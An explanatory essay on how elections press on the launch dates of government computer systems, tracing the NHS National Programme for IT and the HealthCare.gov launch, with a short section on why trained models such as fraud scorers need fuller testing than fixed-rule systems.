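# Election deadlines and unsafe AI deployment in public services

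## How an election can set the launch date of a public system

An electoral deadline is a launch or delivery date that someone in government chooses, moves or defends because of an election. Governments use large computer systems to pay benefits, hold medical records, enrol people in health insurance and look for fraud. A system's go-live is the moment it starts to handle real cases. Before go-live, a fault delays the project team. Afterwards, it can make a claimant miss a payment or produce a demand for money that the claimant does not owe. The date should depend on whether the system is ready, but election dates are set independently of the project's progress, and politicians facing election can often order or refuse a delay.

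A rushed schedule mostly reduces the time for testing, because testing comes last. A team has to work out what the law or policy requires, design the system and build it before it can test the parts together with realistic data and numbers of users. If the earlier stages overrun and the launch date doesn't move, testers get only the time that remains, so tests can be skipped without anyone deciding to skip them.

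### Credit, timing and blame

Credit-claiming is part of the explanation. *Congress*, political scientist David Mayhew's 1974 study of how American legislators pursue re-election, defines it as acting so that people who matter politically believe one is personally responsible for something they wanted from government. People who believe a politician can deliver what they want will want to keep that politician in office. But the claim has to be credible. A member of Congress may get credit for a dam in the home district, but hardly anyone believes a member who takes credit for the national highway programme, because 535 members share the work and voters cannot see who did what.

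A president or a minister in charge of a department can more plausibly claim credit for a whole result. A half-built computer system gives them nothing to show, but a launch gives them an opening day and, soon afterwards, a count of the people served. Mayhew thought it extraordinarily hard to say how many votes such benefits win, but he also thought few members of Congress would wait for precise information before supplying them. A minister's belief that a launch will help is therefore enough to put pressure on a schedule, even if the belief is wrong.

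In 1975, William Nordhaus published the theory of the political business cycle, a formal account of how elections affect the timing of economic policy. He restated it alongside rival theories in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (1989). In the original version, governments want to win elections and voters judge them on their past performance, so governments fight inflation early in their terms and stimulate the economy as the next election approaches.

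*Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* (Dubois, 2016) gives a simplified model of the political business cycle. Output equals its normal level plus γ(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and γ is a positive constant. People expect the inflation they saw in the previous period, so the government can raise output only by pushing inflation above that level. Doing so helps it most just before the vote, because voters have partly forgotten the earlier period. The model divides that period's weight by 1 + ρ, where ρ is a "forgetting rate". The higher ρ is, the wider the range of conditions in which the cycle appears.

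A hurried launch can also benefit a politician before the vote while its problems appear afterwards, though this depends largely on how the system fails. If a website crashes on its first morning, voters see the failure at once and the politician gains nothing by hurrying. But when people receive wrong decisions in individual letters, the errors may take years to add up to a scandal.

The evidence for the economic theory is too mixed to rely on it heavily. Dubois counts several early statistical tests in its favour and about as many against. Critics objected that well-informed voters would see through a pre-election boom, leaving governments no reason to attempt one. Kenneth Rogoff and Anne Sibert answered with a model in which rational voters learn about a government's competence late, so an incompetent government can look capable until after the election. The model fits a computer project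 fairly well, since test results stay inside the project while the launch is public. However, Nordhaus remarked that politicians are often the last to discover their own incompetence, and a minister may know no more about the test results than voters do.

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters feel losses more keenly than gains. They keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, shift responsibility to others, and sometimes give up decision-making power that could have earned them credit. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, later grouped such tactics into three types in *The Blame Game* (2011): arguing about what happened, handing the task to another body, and choosing procedures that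 leave little to criticise.

On this account, a nervous minister should want a risky launch to come after the vote. Elston and Bevan (2019) likewise argue that because voters judge decisions in hindsight, politicians are wary of risk and inclined to adapt old systems gradually. An election can therefore slow a project down as well as speed it up. But once a minister has announced a date, missing it is itself a failure, so the fear of blame that made the minister cautious becomes a reason to keep the date.

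### Three routes from an election to haste

An election sets a launch date most directly when politicians want a system running before the vote. Critics have said this happened with the English health service's national computer programme, begun in 2002. Politicians may want credit for the launch, but a party that expects to lose may also want its system running before its successors can cancel it. *Comparing Blunders in Government* (Jennings and Lodge, 2015), a study of 23 troubled projects in six countries, describes a similar case in construction, where the contract for President Mitterrand's national library in Paris prevented any later president from altering the plans. Politicians can also rush the start of a project. They pressed ahead with the Sydney Opera House and the Scottish Parliament building before anyone had finished or properly assessed the designs, and both projects overran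 their budgets.

An election can also delay work partway through a project, when a government puts off decisions until after the vote. Programmers cannot code an eligibility test until somebody decides who is eligible and how to count income, but publishing those rules before the vote gives opponents something to attack. If a team has 24 months to build a system and spends six of them waiting for the rules, it has only 18 months left unless the end date moves. The launch may come so long after the election that nobody connects the two. HealthCare.gov, the American health-insurance website that opened in October 2013, is the usual example.

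A party may also promise during a campaign that better checks on welfare payments will save a certain sum, and use that sum to pay for other promises. Once the party is in office, the figure goes into the budget, and the government needs a system that delivers the savings each year. Each month of delay leaves the budget short, which creates pressure to launch quickly. Safeguards can also reduce the savings, because caseworkers must be paid to review decisions and a trial may show that many of the flagged claimants are honest. Australia's governing Coalition made such a pledge in its 2016 campaign, while the welfare debt scheme later known as Robodebt was getting under way.

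A law can also set a start date that falls just after an election. A US law of July 2025 gives most states until January 1, 2027 to begin checking whether certain adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, meet a work requirement. That deadline is about eight weeks after the November 2026 midterm elections. Legislators may like such a date because people vote before anyone loses coverage. They may equally have chosen it because the start of a calendar year is convenient for administrators. In either case, the people building the system cannot change the date, and legislators busy campaigning are poorly placed to do so.

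### Who decides, and what delay costs them

On paper, the decision to go live usually belongs to a senior official. In Washington State, *Project Go-Live Readiness Decision Governance*, a policy of the state technology agency WaTech, gives the decision to a project's steering committee and executive sponsor. They must consider whether the staff who will support and use the system are ready, as well as whether the software is. In Britain, each major project has a senior responsible owner, and UK government guidance makes that official personally accountable to Parliament for delivery decisions, "in line with the policy position agreed by Ministers". If ministers have made the launch date part of the policy, the official is accountable for delivering to a date the ministers chose.

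The owner works under more senior officials and the minister. For example, the Home Office's *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Emergency Services Mobile Communications Programme* makes the owner answerable to a director-general, under the oversight of the department's top civil servant and the Secretary of State. The top civil servant is normally also the accounting officer, who answers for the department's spending. UK government guidance (2023) requires accounting officers to judge whether a project can go ahead "accurately, sustainably, and to the intended timetable". Outside reviewers also examine the project shortly before launch and advise the owner. The UK government's *Gate 4 review* calls this stage readiness for service.

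Delay affects ministers and officials differently. A minister who postpones a launch loses the opening day and has to explain a missed promise, while one who goes ahead may have moved to another post by the time the errors come to light. Officials have less protection. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found that seeing performance data made elected politicians more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. An official can therefore expect much of the blame for a bad launch and little credit for a good one. This gives officials a reason to ask for more time, but they have to ask the minister who wants the date.

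Whether a supplier can accept delay depends on its contract. A firm paid by the day can, while a firm on a fixed price with penalties for lateness has a reason to call the system ready. Jennings and Lodge describe TollCollect, a consortium that was late in delivering a road-toll system for lorries in Germany. The federal government began proceedings in 2005 to seek compensation for the lost revenue, and they were still unresolved ten years later. Jennings and Lodge also note that when governments set up separate companies to run large projects, those companies have to choose when to tell politicians about delays and overruns. Claimants and patients, who are harmed by a system's errors, normally have no part in deciding when it launches.

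### Fixed rules and trained models

Many of the older public systems contained no AI. They made automated decisions, which are decisions about a person made with little or no human judgment. The systems followed fixed rules written by a programmer, such as stopping a payment if recorded income exceeds the limit. A lawyer or auditor can read such a rule and compare it with the statute. The same facts always give the same result, so one well-chosen test case can expose an error that would affect everyone in the same position.

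Engineers train a model by fitting it to past cases. The model might score the likelihood of fraud or, if it is a large language model, write an answer to a claimant's question. An auditor can learn little from reading the code about how the model will treat a given person. Testers have to run it on many cases with known answers, count the mistakes separately for different groups of people, and repeat this when the population or the rules change.

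Counting false positives matters because a model that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. About 85% of the flagged claims are then false positives.

Launch decisions about older systems are still relevant to AI systems because the same ministers, officials and suppliers make them, under the same budgets and electoral calendar. With AI, though, a rushed launch can mean losing evidence about how well the model works. It can take months to investigate whether a flagged claimant committed fraud, so a fixed launch date can leave no time to collect that evidence. A department can also buy a ready-made model and connect it within weeks, which makes an early date look more feasible than it would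 for a system built from scratch.

### Telling an election's effect from other causes

Three questions help to separate an election's part in a failure from everything else that went wrong: who set the date, whether documents from the time mention the election or public credit, and whether the work would have been done differently without the election. The same questions apply to every case from the health service's programme onward.

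A minister, a legislature, a contract or the end of a budget year may set the launch date, and a date set before any campaign began is weak evidence of electoral pressure. Minutes, emails and briefings from the time are the best evidence of motive. If they don't mention winning votes, that proves little, since few officials would write down such a motive. It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the pressure of an election. Universal Credit, Britain's merged benefit for people of working age, suffered from rapid turnover among its leaders, a shortage of computing expertise and what auditors called a "fortress" mentality. A later date alone would not have fixed any of these problems.

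Accounts written after a failure need care because they tend to settle on one cause. Jennings and Lodge complain that much of the writing on government blunders reflects the author's own politics and relies on the recollections of participants who are explaining away their own part. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Official inquiries are slanted too. Britain's National Audit Office is not allowed to comment on political choices, so a reader who relied on its reports alone would conclude that administrators were mostly at fault, while a minister's opponents have every reason to blame the minister.

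Jennings and Lodge looked for four sources of trouble in each project: political over-excitement, the constitutional system, the choice of policy tool, and weak administrative capacity. Political over-excitement helped to explain rash commitments and a reluctance to abandon them, but it did not fully explain the failures. Because they chose only projects that had gone wrong, their comparison does not show how often a politically chosen date turns out well.

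## The NHS National Programme for IT, 2002 to 2011

The National Programme for IT was an attempt to computerise the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Its main aim was to give every patient an electronic record that hospitals and family doctors could share. It also covered online booking of hospital appointments, electronic prescriptions and a broadband network linking NHS sites. Ministers agreed the timetable at a seminar in 10 Downing Street in February 2002 and launched the programme that June.

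### The Downing Street seminar

Prime Minister Tony Blair chaired the seminar on 18 February 2002. Health ministers, senior officials and representatives of Microsoft and Cisco attended. *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (Campion-Awwad, Hayton and colleagues, 2014), a case history by four University of Cambridge master's students, reports that the seminar lasted 90 minutes and that Blair stayed for half of it. According to Computer Weekly's *NPfIT went ahead after prime minister had 10-minute briefing*, Sir John Pattison, the Department of Health director who presented the plan, later told the BBC that the officials had ten minutes to make their case.

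When they discussed how long the work would take, Pattison "swallowed hard" and offered three years. Blair replied, "How about two years?" They settled on two years and nine months from April 2003, when the extra money was due to arrive, so the target was December 2005. Richard Bacon, a Conservative MP and persistent critic of the programme, gave this account in a speech published in Parallel Parliament's *Information Technology (NHS)* (2011). Bacon belonged to a rival party, but Pattison had told a conference much the same story about a month after the seminar, according to Digital Health's *DH presents blueprint for IT transformation* (2002).

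The government withheld most of its papers on the seminar until a freedom-of-information ruling, the Information Commissioner's Office's *Cabinet Office* (2007), obliged it to disclose more. Digital Health described the released papers in February 2008. According to a summary among them, Blair asked whether the programme could go faster, because speed would support the government's health reforms and provide "visible evidence of NHS modernisation to patients and the public". Peter Gershon, who ran the government's procurement office, thought the time before contracts could be shortened if those involved knew clearly what they wanted. Digital Health found no sign in the papers that anyone told Blair three years was too short. Campion-Awwad and colleagues say that nobody took minutes, so the summary may leave out objections.

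The plan the Department of Health published in June 2002 applied the December 2005 deadline only to the first phase. By then, the booking service, the national patient record and half of the prescription service were to be running. Every NHS trust, a body that runs hospitals or other services, was to be introducing parts of its own electronic records. Later phases ran to 2010. In the speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Bacon said that the original document had a further appendix, omitted from the published version, that put the cost at £5 billion and scored the risk at 53 out of 72.

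### Consultation, warnings and contracts

The Department published a draft specification for the patient records in late July 2002 and closed the consultation at the end of August. It received more than 190 responses in those five weeks. Campion-Awwad and colleagues report that the draft drew largely on documents from other purchases and that the Department recognised it had allowed too little time.

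Reviewers from Gershon's procurement office completed the programme's first gateway review, a short outside check on whether a project should proceed, in July 2002. They were satisfied with its funding and senior management support, but called the timetable for choosing suppliers and signing contracts "hyper-ambitious" and concluded that the programme was "not yet in a position to proceed to procurement stage". They wanted the team to spend the next months planning and preparing, and to involve the systems' future users. Whitfield (2009), in *It's history (repeating itself)*, quotes their complaint about a "head office" mindset, in which people at the centre thought up ideas and passed them down.

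The reviewers could only advise, and the purchase went ahead. Digital Health's *Gateway Review Recommends ICRS be put on Hold* (2002) reported that a second review had advised pausing work on the records project, partly because nobody had dealt with the problems found by the first. The article relied on unnamed industry sources, and Digital Health could not confirm their account. Ministers kept the reviews confidential, and Hansard's *NHS IT Programme* records that the health minister John Hutton declined to publish them when an MP asked. The NHS released them in 2009, so voters in the 2005 election could not have read the warnings.

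Richard Granger, a former consultant who had overseen the introduction of London's congestion charge, took over the programme in autumn 2002. His unit procured all the main contracts between February 2003 and February 2004. By comparison, the government took an average of 27 months to procure a single major project under its private finance scheme, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006). Bidders for the records contracts had about five weeks to respond to a 500-page specification. Four suppliers won five ten-year regional contracts worth about £5 billion in total.

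The auditors praised this speed at the time. Competition had cut £6.8 billion from the suppliers' opening bids. Prices were fixed and suppliers would be paid only for systems that worked, which gave taxpayers some protection. By March 2006 the programme had spent £654 million on the main contracts, less than half of what it had expected to spend by then. But most of the records systems had not yet been delivered, so the auditors could assess only the procurement.

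The Department had also decided to finish most of the buying before it involved NHS staff widely. It feared raising expectations it might not meet, and it was short of people to do the work. Anthony Nowlan, the NHS information specialist whom Pattison had asked to bring in clinicians, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the haste to buy was overriding checks on whether the systems were achievable or useful. Peter Hutton, the professor who chaired the programme's clinical advisory board, wrote to the NHS chief executive in March 2004 that the systems under contract might not meet the programme's goals. Hutton resigned under pressure less than three weeks later.

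Buyers also had little finished software to examine. Campion-Awwad and colleagues note that the eight shortlisted bidders offered only three products. Three of the five regions depended on one of these, iSoft's Lorenzo. Bidders gave demonstrations and ran user tests in September and October 2003, but a management consultant who worked for several trusts told the committee that the buyers had selected Lorenzo from paper descriptions and a few prototype demonstrations.

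### Delays, departures and dismantling

The first new records systems were due to be running by summer 2005. Whitfield reports that Gateway reviewers of London that summer found a delay of about 12 months and no agreed plan for supplying the capital's general hospitals. Fujitsu, the supplier for the south of England, had just replaced its American software with another American product, and BT later did the same in London. In the other three regions, Accenture and CSC were waiting for the Lorenzo software. A confidential study they commissioned concluded in February 2006 that there was "no believable plan for releases".

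The next month, Accenture set aside $450 million for losses, and it left the programme in September 2006. Granger had warned that a supplier that left would owe half the value of its contracts, about £1 billion in Accenture's case, but Accenture paid £63 million. CSC took over its regions, although CSC had no finished software either. After talks on changing Fujitsu's contract failed in 2008, the Department terminated it, leaving two of the original four suppliers.

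Some of the systems that did go live worked badly. In 2006 a complaint on behalf of 79 doctors and administrators at Milton Keynes hospital described software that froze and lost files, possibly putting patients at risk. Some systems could not produce children's vaccination records, and, according to one report, up to 3,000 children were behind with their vaccinations.

The original plan was to finish the records systems by 2010. In 2008 the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2008) put the likely date at 2014-15. Three years later, the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) doubted that the suppliers could finish even by 2015-16, although the Department had by then cut the number of systems it wanted. The auditors counted the systems as follows:

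| Type of organisation | Systems in the original contracts | Systems in the contracts, March 2011 | Delivered by March 2011 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acute (general hospital) trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| Family doctors' practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

These figures leave out 81 older systems that CSC installed as a stopgap. They are also uncertain. For acute trusts in the North, Midlands and East, the audit reports ten deliveries in its text but four in its table. The auditors complained that the Department and its suppliers could not agree on basic information.

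By March 2011 the programme had spent about £6.4 billion of a planned £11.4 billion. The National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on records systems was not value for money, and had no confidence that the next £4.3 billion would be better spent. In London the Department had dropped every family doctor's practice, the ambulance service and about half the acute trusts from the contract, yet this saved only £73 million of the £1,021 million price. The Department replied that more than half of England's trusts had received systems and that the money had not been wasted.

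The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats promised in their 2010 election campaigns to scrap the programme or change it drastically. Their coalition government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the programme. It could not easily end the contracts because the Department had weakened its negotiating position by failing to meet some of its own obligations, such as finding enough trusts willing to take the systems. In 2013 the Public Accounts Committee found that the public was still paying for the failures.

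That year the Department reported benefits so far of £3.7 billion and costs of £7.3 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Costs of NPfIT significantly greater than benefits, says Department of Health*. The Department forecast benefits of £10.7 billion and costs of £9.8 billion over the systems' whole life. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* called that forecast very uncertain.

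### Did the 2005 election set the timetable?

Campion-Awwad and colleagues write that Blair pushed for a short timetable so that he would have something tangible to show voters by the general election due in 2005. They cite two articles from 2008. One appears to be the Digital Health report on the released papers, which does not mention an election, so the claim depends on the other article or on the students' own reading of events. Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester had made a similar claim a year before their paper, in the Development Informatics Group's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, but cited no document showing this motive.

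In March 2002, before anything had gone wrong, the Digital Health reporter who covered Pattison's speech remarked that the timescale was tight for a government hoping to impress the electorate by the next election. The comment was the reporter's, not Pattison's, but it shows that the connection between the date and the election was not invented in hindsight.

The dates fit the claim only loosely. Britain voted on 5 May 2005, seven months before the December deadline, so a programme delivered on schedule would still have missed the election. But nobody at the February 2002 seminar could have known the polling date. Blair had called the June 2001 election after only four years, but he could legally delay the next one until the middle of 2006, so a December 2005 target might still have come before the vote. If Blair's two years also ran from April 2003, they would have ended in April 2005, a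 few weeks before polling day. This is suggestive, but no document from the seminar links the two dates.

The phrase about visible evidence is better support for an electoral motive. It shows that Blair wanted patients and the public, who are also voters, to notice the results, which is close to credit-claiming. However, he had promised large increases in health spending, so he had reasons to show results in any year, and he might have wanted early progress to keep the reforms moving inside the NHS. It is reasonable to conclude that Blair shortened the timetable partly so that the public would see results, though an electoral motive is plausible but unproven.

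It is even harder to show that an election caused the failure. Blair's intervention took only three months off Pattison's estimate, which would have put the deadline in spring 2006, and the records systems ran years late. But Pattison may have offered less time than the work needed. Bacon quotes him as saying "I knew I had to get the answer right", which suggests he was judging what the prime minister would accept. If so, political pressure affected the estimate before Blair spoke, and nobody can say how long the estimate would have been without it.

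### Other explanations for the failure

Health computing projects often failed even without such a seminar. Campion-Awwad and colleagues cite a 2001 estimate that 60 to 80% of them failed. A regional scheme in Wessex began in 1984 and collapsed in 1990 after weak management and poor budget control. Another scheme, which seven trusts tried from 1988, had saved £3.3 million by 1995 instead of the £10.4 million its planners expected. A far larger programme would have been risky on any timetable.

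Campion-Awwad and colleagues put much of the blame on central design. The 1998 strategy had let trusts own their systems while the centre set common standards. The 2002 programme bought systems for them, in regions of seven to thirteen million people, although hospitals recorded information and organised their work in different ways. The Department had a case for central buying, because local buying had been slow and had left hospitals with systems that did not connect. Even the 2002 gateway reviewers reported wide agreement on central management, provided local bodies controlled how they introduced the systems. From 2009 the Department let acute trusts build on the systems they already had. Three specialists told Campion-Awwad and colleagues that the 1998 strategy could have worked with enough time and good project management.

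Central buying alone is unlikely to explain the programme's failures, because parts of the programme succeeded. The National Audit Office reported that the broadband network had reached 18,000 sites by January 2007, two months early. By 2008 every acute trust had a system for storing and sharing digital X-rays, and the Department later said that the share of X-rays reported within 48 hours had risen from 40% to 75%. The network was part of the original plan and had the same political backing as the patient records, but it did not require hospitals to agree on how doctors should record their work. The X-ray system came from discussions with health professionals and from plans older than the programme. It became part of the programme only in September 2004, so it never had to meet the timetable agreed at the seminar.

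The online booking software arrived on time, but by 2011 only about 52% of first outpatient referrals went through it, compared with the 90% planners had expected. Out-of-date hospital systems and problems in clinics limited its use, which reduced the benefit that ministers had promised.

Heeks argued that the political timetable led to all the programme's departures from good practice. His argument is convincing for the five-week consultation and the rushed contracts, but less so for the weak involvement of clinicians. The Department chose to postpone involving them, and according to Bacon, Granger regarded many of the doctors' objections as special pleading. More time would not necessarily have changed that decision or his opinion.

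No one wrote a business case setting the expected benefits of the whole programme against its costs. Campion-Awwad and colleagues suggest that Blair's determination may partly explain this. They also note that a review of long-term health spending had recommended doubling the NHS computing budget and that, with funds available, the Treasury did not require the detailed analysis it normally would. The National Audit Office found in 2006 that no one had shown that the financial benefits would exceed the costs. The Treasury had approved the spending anyway, reasoning that the aim was better care, not savings.

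Frequent changes of leadership made it harder to correct these mistakes. Pattison left at the end of 2003, and the next two people responsible for winning over NHS staff each lasted about six months. The suppliers also had failings. iSoft had told its shareholders that Lorenzo would be available from early 2004, but three of Lorenzo's planned releases still did not exist in 2011. Delaying the contracts by a few months would have helped only if the Department had used the time to check how much of the software iSoft had written.

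## HealthCare.gov and Cover Oregon, 2010 to 2015

HealthCare.gov is the federal website where people in most American states can compare and buy private health insurance. The Affordable Care Act, which President Barack Obama signed in March 2010, called for an online insurance marketplace, or exchange, in every state. The federal government had to run one for any state that did not build its own. The federal site opened on 1 October 2013, almost eleven months after Obama's re-election, and began to fail within two hours. Critics accuse the White House of putting off decisions until after the 2012 election, which left the builders to rush, whereas critics of the NHS programme accused Tony Blair of hurrying it to suit an election.

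The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first gave the project to a small new office. In January 2011 it moved the work to one of its agencies, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes. CMS hired a contractor, CGI Federal, to build the core of the site, which would determine eligibility, store plan details and track payments. Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from a 2016 study by the department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, whose staff interviewed 86 people and reviewed thousands of documents.

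### The pause before the 2012 election

After the launch, CBS News' *Did White House Obamacare guidance stop ahead of 2012 election?* used the HHS website to count the proposed regulations and guidance documents the department had issued under the law. It found 109 up to 31 August 2012, or roughly four a month since the law passed, but none from 1 September until late November, after the election on 6 November. An HHS official closely involved in the work said the administration had stopped issuing proposed rules until after the vote, and another insider said some had been ready in June or July.

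Three weeks before the election, the health-policy journalist Reichard (2012) reported that many people assumed the administration was holding up major rules. States and insurers were waiting for at least six, none of which was on the public list of rules under review at the White House budget office, a stage that could take weeks or months. The article appeared a year before the website failed, so the suspicion did not come from hindsight.

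The administration denied any political motive. A White House spokesman told CBS News that HHS alone was responsible for issuing the regulations and had set the timetable without influence from the White House or the campaign. In December 2013 the Washington Post reported that the White House had delayed rules across the government, including some on pollution and worker safety. The administration replied that it had reviewed rules much as earlier administrations had, according to CBS News' *W.H. delayed Obamacare, EPA rules till after 2012 election*. It had repeatedly called any delay past the election a coincidence.

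But seven current and former officials told the Post that the motives for many of the delays were clearly political, according to the Cato Institute's *Obama playing politics regulation thats old news*, which quotes the newspaper. Some agency officials were instructed to hold proposals back for up to a year, according to *White House delayed rules before election* (2013), The Japan Times' reprint of the story. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported that the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, also found that reviews took longer in 2011 and 2012 because of concerns about issuing costly or controversial rules before the election. The missing health rules had not yet reached review, so this finding supports the general pattern more than this case. The evidence of an electoral motive is still stronger here than for the Downing Street seminar, although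 most of the officials who described that motive spoke anonymously.

The wait for the Supreme Court to rule on the law also slowed the rules, according to one contractor, who told the HHS Office of Inspector General that regulations "slowed to a trickle." But the Court upheld the requirement to buy insurance in June 2012, so the case cannot explain a silence that began in September.

States were also slow to decide whether to build their own exchanges. In WGBH's *How politics set the stage for the Obamacare website meltdown* (2013), the former HHS official Jay Angoff recalled that the administration had "begged states to cooperate" and had wrongly assumed that federal money would win over even Republican states. The Washington Post's investigation of the launch, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *HealthCare.gov*, found that the administration kept giving states more time partly because White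 House officials hoped more of them would be willing to build exchanges after the election. If so, the election contributed to this delay too.

The two delays made each other worse. In October 2012 a state governor wrote to HHS that the lack of guidance had contributed to the state's decision to use the federal marketplace. HHS leaders had once thought that as few as eight states would do so. Eventually 36 did, and CMS could not determine how large a system it needed until early 2013.

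### One delayed rule

Insurers and builders were waiting for rules such as the one on "essential health benefits". The law named ten categories of care that plans had to cover from 2014, including hospital treatment, prescription drugs and maternity care, but left HHS to define them. HHS's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Standards Related to Essential Health Benefits* (2012) let each state choose an existing insurance plan as a benchmark for others to match. It also explained how to grade plans by the share of covered costs they would pay for a standard population: 60% for bronze, 70% for silver, 80% for gold and 90% for platinum. Members would pay the rest.

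HHS released the proposal on 20 November 2012, two weeks after the election, according to CMS's *Essential Health Benefits, Actuarial Value, and Accreditation Standards*. The Daily Herald reports that CMS had drafted it months earlier.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2011 | HHS outlines its approach in a bulletin, which draws about 11,000 comments |
| January and February 2012 | HHS lists possible benchmark plans and answers common questions |
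| 20 July 2012 | HHS publishes a rule for collecting data on the benchmark plans |
| 6 November 2012 | Obama wins re-election |
| 20 November 2012 | HHS releases the proposed rule |
| 26 November 2012 | The Federal Register, the government's official journal, prints it |
| 26 December 2012 | The period for public comment ends |
| 25 February 2013 | The Federal Register prints the final rule |
| 1 October 2013 | HealthCare.gov opens |

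The same issue of the Federal Register carried CMS's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Health Insurance Market Rules; Rate Review* (2012), which dealt with fair premiums. Insurers needed both rules to finish designing and pricing their plans. Reichard quotes Dan Durham of the insurers' trade association, who told Congress that, without guidance soon, companies would struggle to finish their products, arrange enough doctors and hospitals, get state approval and train staff by October 2013.

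The builders also needed these decisions, because they had to know what a plan must contain to design a site that stores plans and lets people compare them. CMS was still making such decisions after the election. Researchers have since tested statistically whether the health law's rushed rules were lower in quality.

The damage from this one rule is easy to exaggerate. The 2011 bulletin had already told insurers roughly what to expect. In October 2012 Tony Clapsis, an aide to Senate Democrats, said that the states most active in building exchanges felt they had more than enough information. Insurers joined the marketplace in time, and HHS staff later counted their participation among the things that had gone well. The main damage was probably to the building and testing of the website.

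### From January 2013 to the launch

By January 2013 CMS knew almost exactly which states would use the site, and it had nine months left. CGI was using the "agile" method, in which programmers build and test software in small pieces, often two weeks at a time. The method suits a project whose details are unsettled, but it also made late changes easier to request. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CMS redesigned the pages users would see long after CGI had begun work on them. It also decided late whether every member of a family had to prove their identity or only one. A source told CBS News that CGI did not receive its last technical requirements until May and had to throw out and redo about a third of its work.

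CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. Eleven technical reports came from a firm called TurningPoint, which in April 2013 listed poor planning for the number of users among the ten greatest risks. CMS showed these reports only to technical staff, not to the senior officials who had the power to postpone the launch. The consulting firm McKinsey, hired by the HHS secretary, gave its recommendations only to those officials. The deputy chief information officer at CMS, who led the technical work, did not know what McKinsey had found.

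In May CMS asked CGI for a simple tool that would let people create accounts from 1 July. CGI missed the date, and a week later CMS staff found 105 defects in the tool. One official called it "our first inkling into how bad things were". On 17 August a CGI employee told CMS that the company's share of the exchange was 55% complete, according to the Daily Herald. CMS added 60 staff to the 51 already on the project, but the new staff had little time to learn a complex system. CMS also postponed the Spanish-language site, the small-business site and a tool for viewing plans before completing an application.

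Testing suffered most, because the parts arrived too late for anyone to complete an end-to-end test, which follows a customer's application through the whole system. Experts told CBS News that the site had needed four to six months of testing but got only days. CMS's technical team told the HHS Office of Inspector General that launching on time had taken priority, and one official described the launch as a test. CMS had fixed faults in an earlier programme, the Medicare drug benefit, after its launch, and expected to do the same with HealthCare.gov. But that launch had also been delayed by three weeks, so the precedent could equally have supported a delay.

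On 5 September White House officials attended a demonstration of the site. Some staff secretly hoped it would fail, so that the officials would postpone the opening. It worked, but CMS was showing a simplified version. In a limited test three weeks later, the real site could handle far fewer users than planned, and CMS asked another contractor to double its computing capacity in 72 hours.

Every federal system needs a security approval before it operates. This approval was the closest thing to a stop rule, meaning a result fixed in advance that halts a launch. On 24 September the chief information security officer at CMS warned that testing of the core system was incomplete. Three days later the head of CMS, Marilyn Tavenner, signed a temporary approval that gave staff six months to finish the tests after the site opened.

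### The October date

The law required the exchanges to be operating by 1 January 2014 but left HHS to decide when people could start enrolling. HHS chose 1 October 2013. CMS had originally planned to open on 1 July, but in mid-2012 it postponed the opening by three months. Some CMS staff and contractors still believed that Congress had fixed the October date, and even Reichard described it as a legal requirement.

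Between January and October 2013, however, CMS's leaders never formally discussed another delay. CGI did not ask for one because it thought the White House's public promise ruled out a delay. Some officials feared that a postponement would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. Brookings' *Mega-Scale IT projects in the public sector* reports that most people on the project knew it was failing, but that no one could change the president's date.

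The January deadline would still have limited any delay. People originally had to choose a plan by 15 December for their insurance to start on 1 January. HHS could have opened the site a few weeks late, or opened it to a few states first, but waiting another half-year for full testing would have required a change in the law. The House of Representatives was repeatedly voting to repeal or alter the law, so the administration had good reason not to ask for that change.

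On 1 October, 250,000 people tried to use the site at the same time, about five times the number expected. Only six submitted an application and chose a plan that day. The federal government shut down the same morning because Congress had not agreed its funding. For 16 days, the main CMS offices working on the marketplace had about a third of their usual staff.

### Two months of repair and a slower second year

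On 22 October, HHS announced a new manager for the repair, and engineers from technology companies joined the work. They chose to correct the existing code because starting again would have taken too long. CMS brought the separate teams into one command centre in Maryland and told them to work together regardless of employer or rank. It also put QSSI, already a contractor on the project, in charge of coordinating the technical work. Until then CMS had tried to do this itself, though few of its staff had experience with projects that large.

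HHS promised that the site would work for most users by the end of November, without first asking the CMS managers at the command centre whether that was realistic. The managers met the deadline. The site's uptime rose from 42% in early November to more than 90% by the end of the month. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December, and 5.4 million by the end of the first enrolment period. The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million. CGI's contract covered its costs and added a fixed fee, so CMS had to pay the company to fix defects in its own work.

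Some problems were harder for the public to see and took longer to address. Outside engineers came in within three weeks of the home page crashing, but applicants whose details, such as income or citizenship, did not match government records waited months for a decision. In February 2014 CMS still could not resolve about 2.6 million of 2.9 million such cases. Most were cleared by September, when CMS also sent notices ending the insurance of 115,000 people who had not supplied documents.

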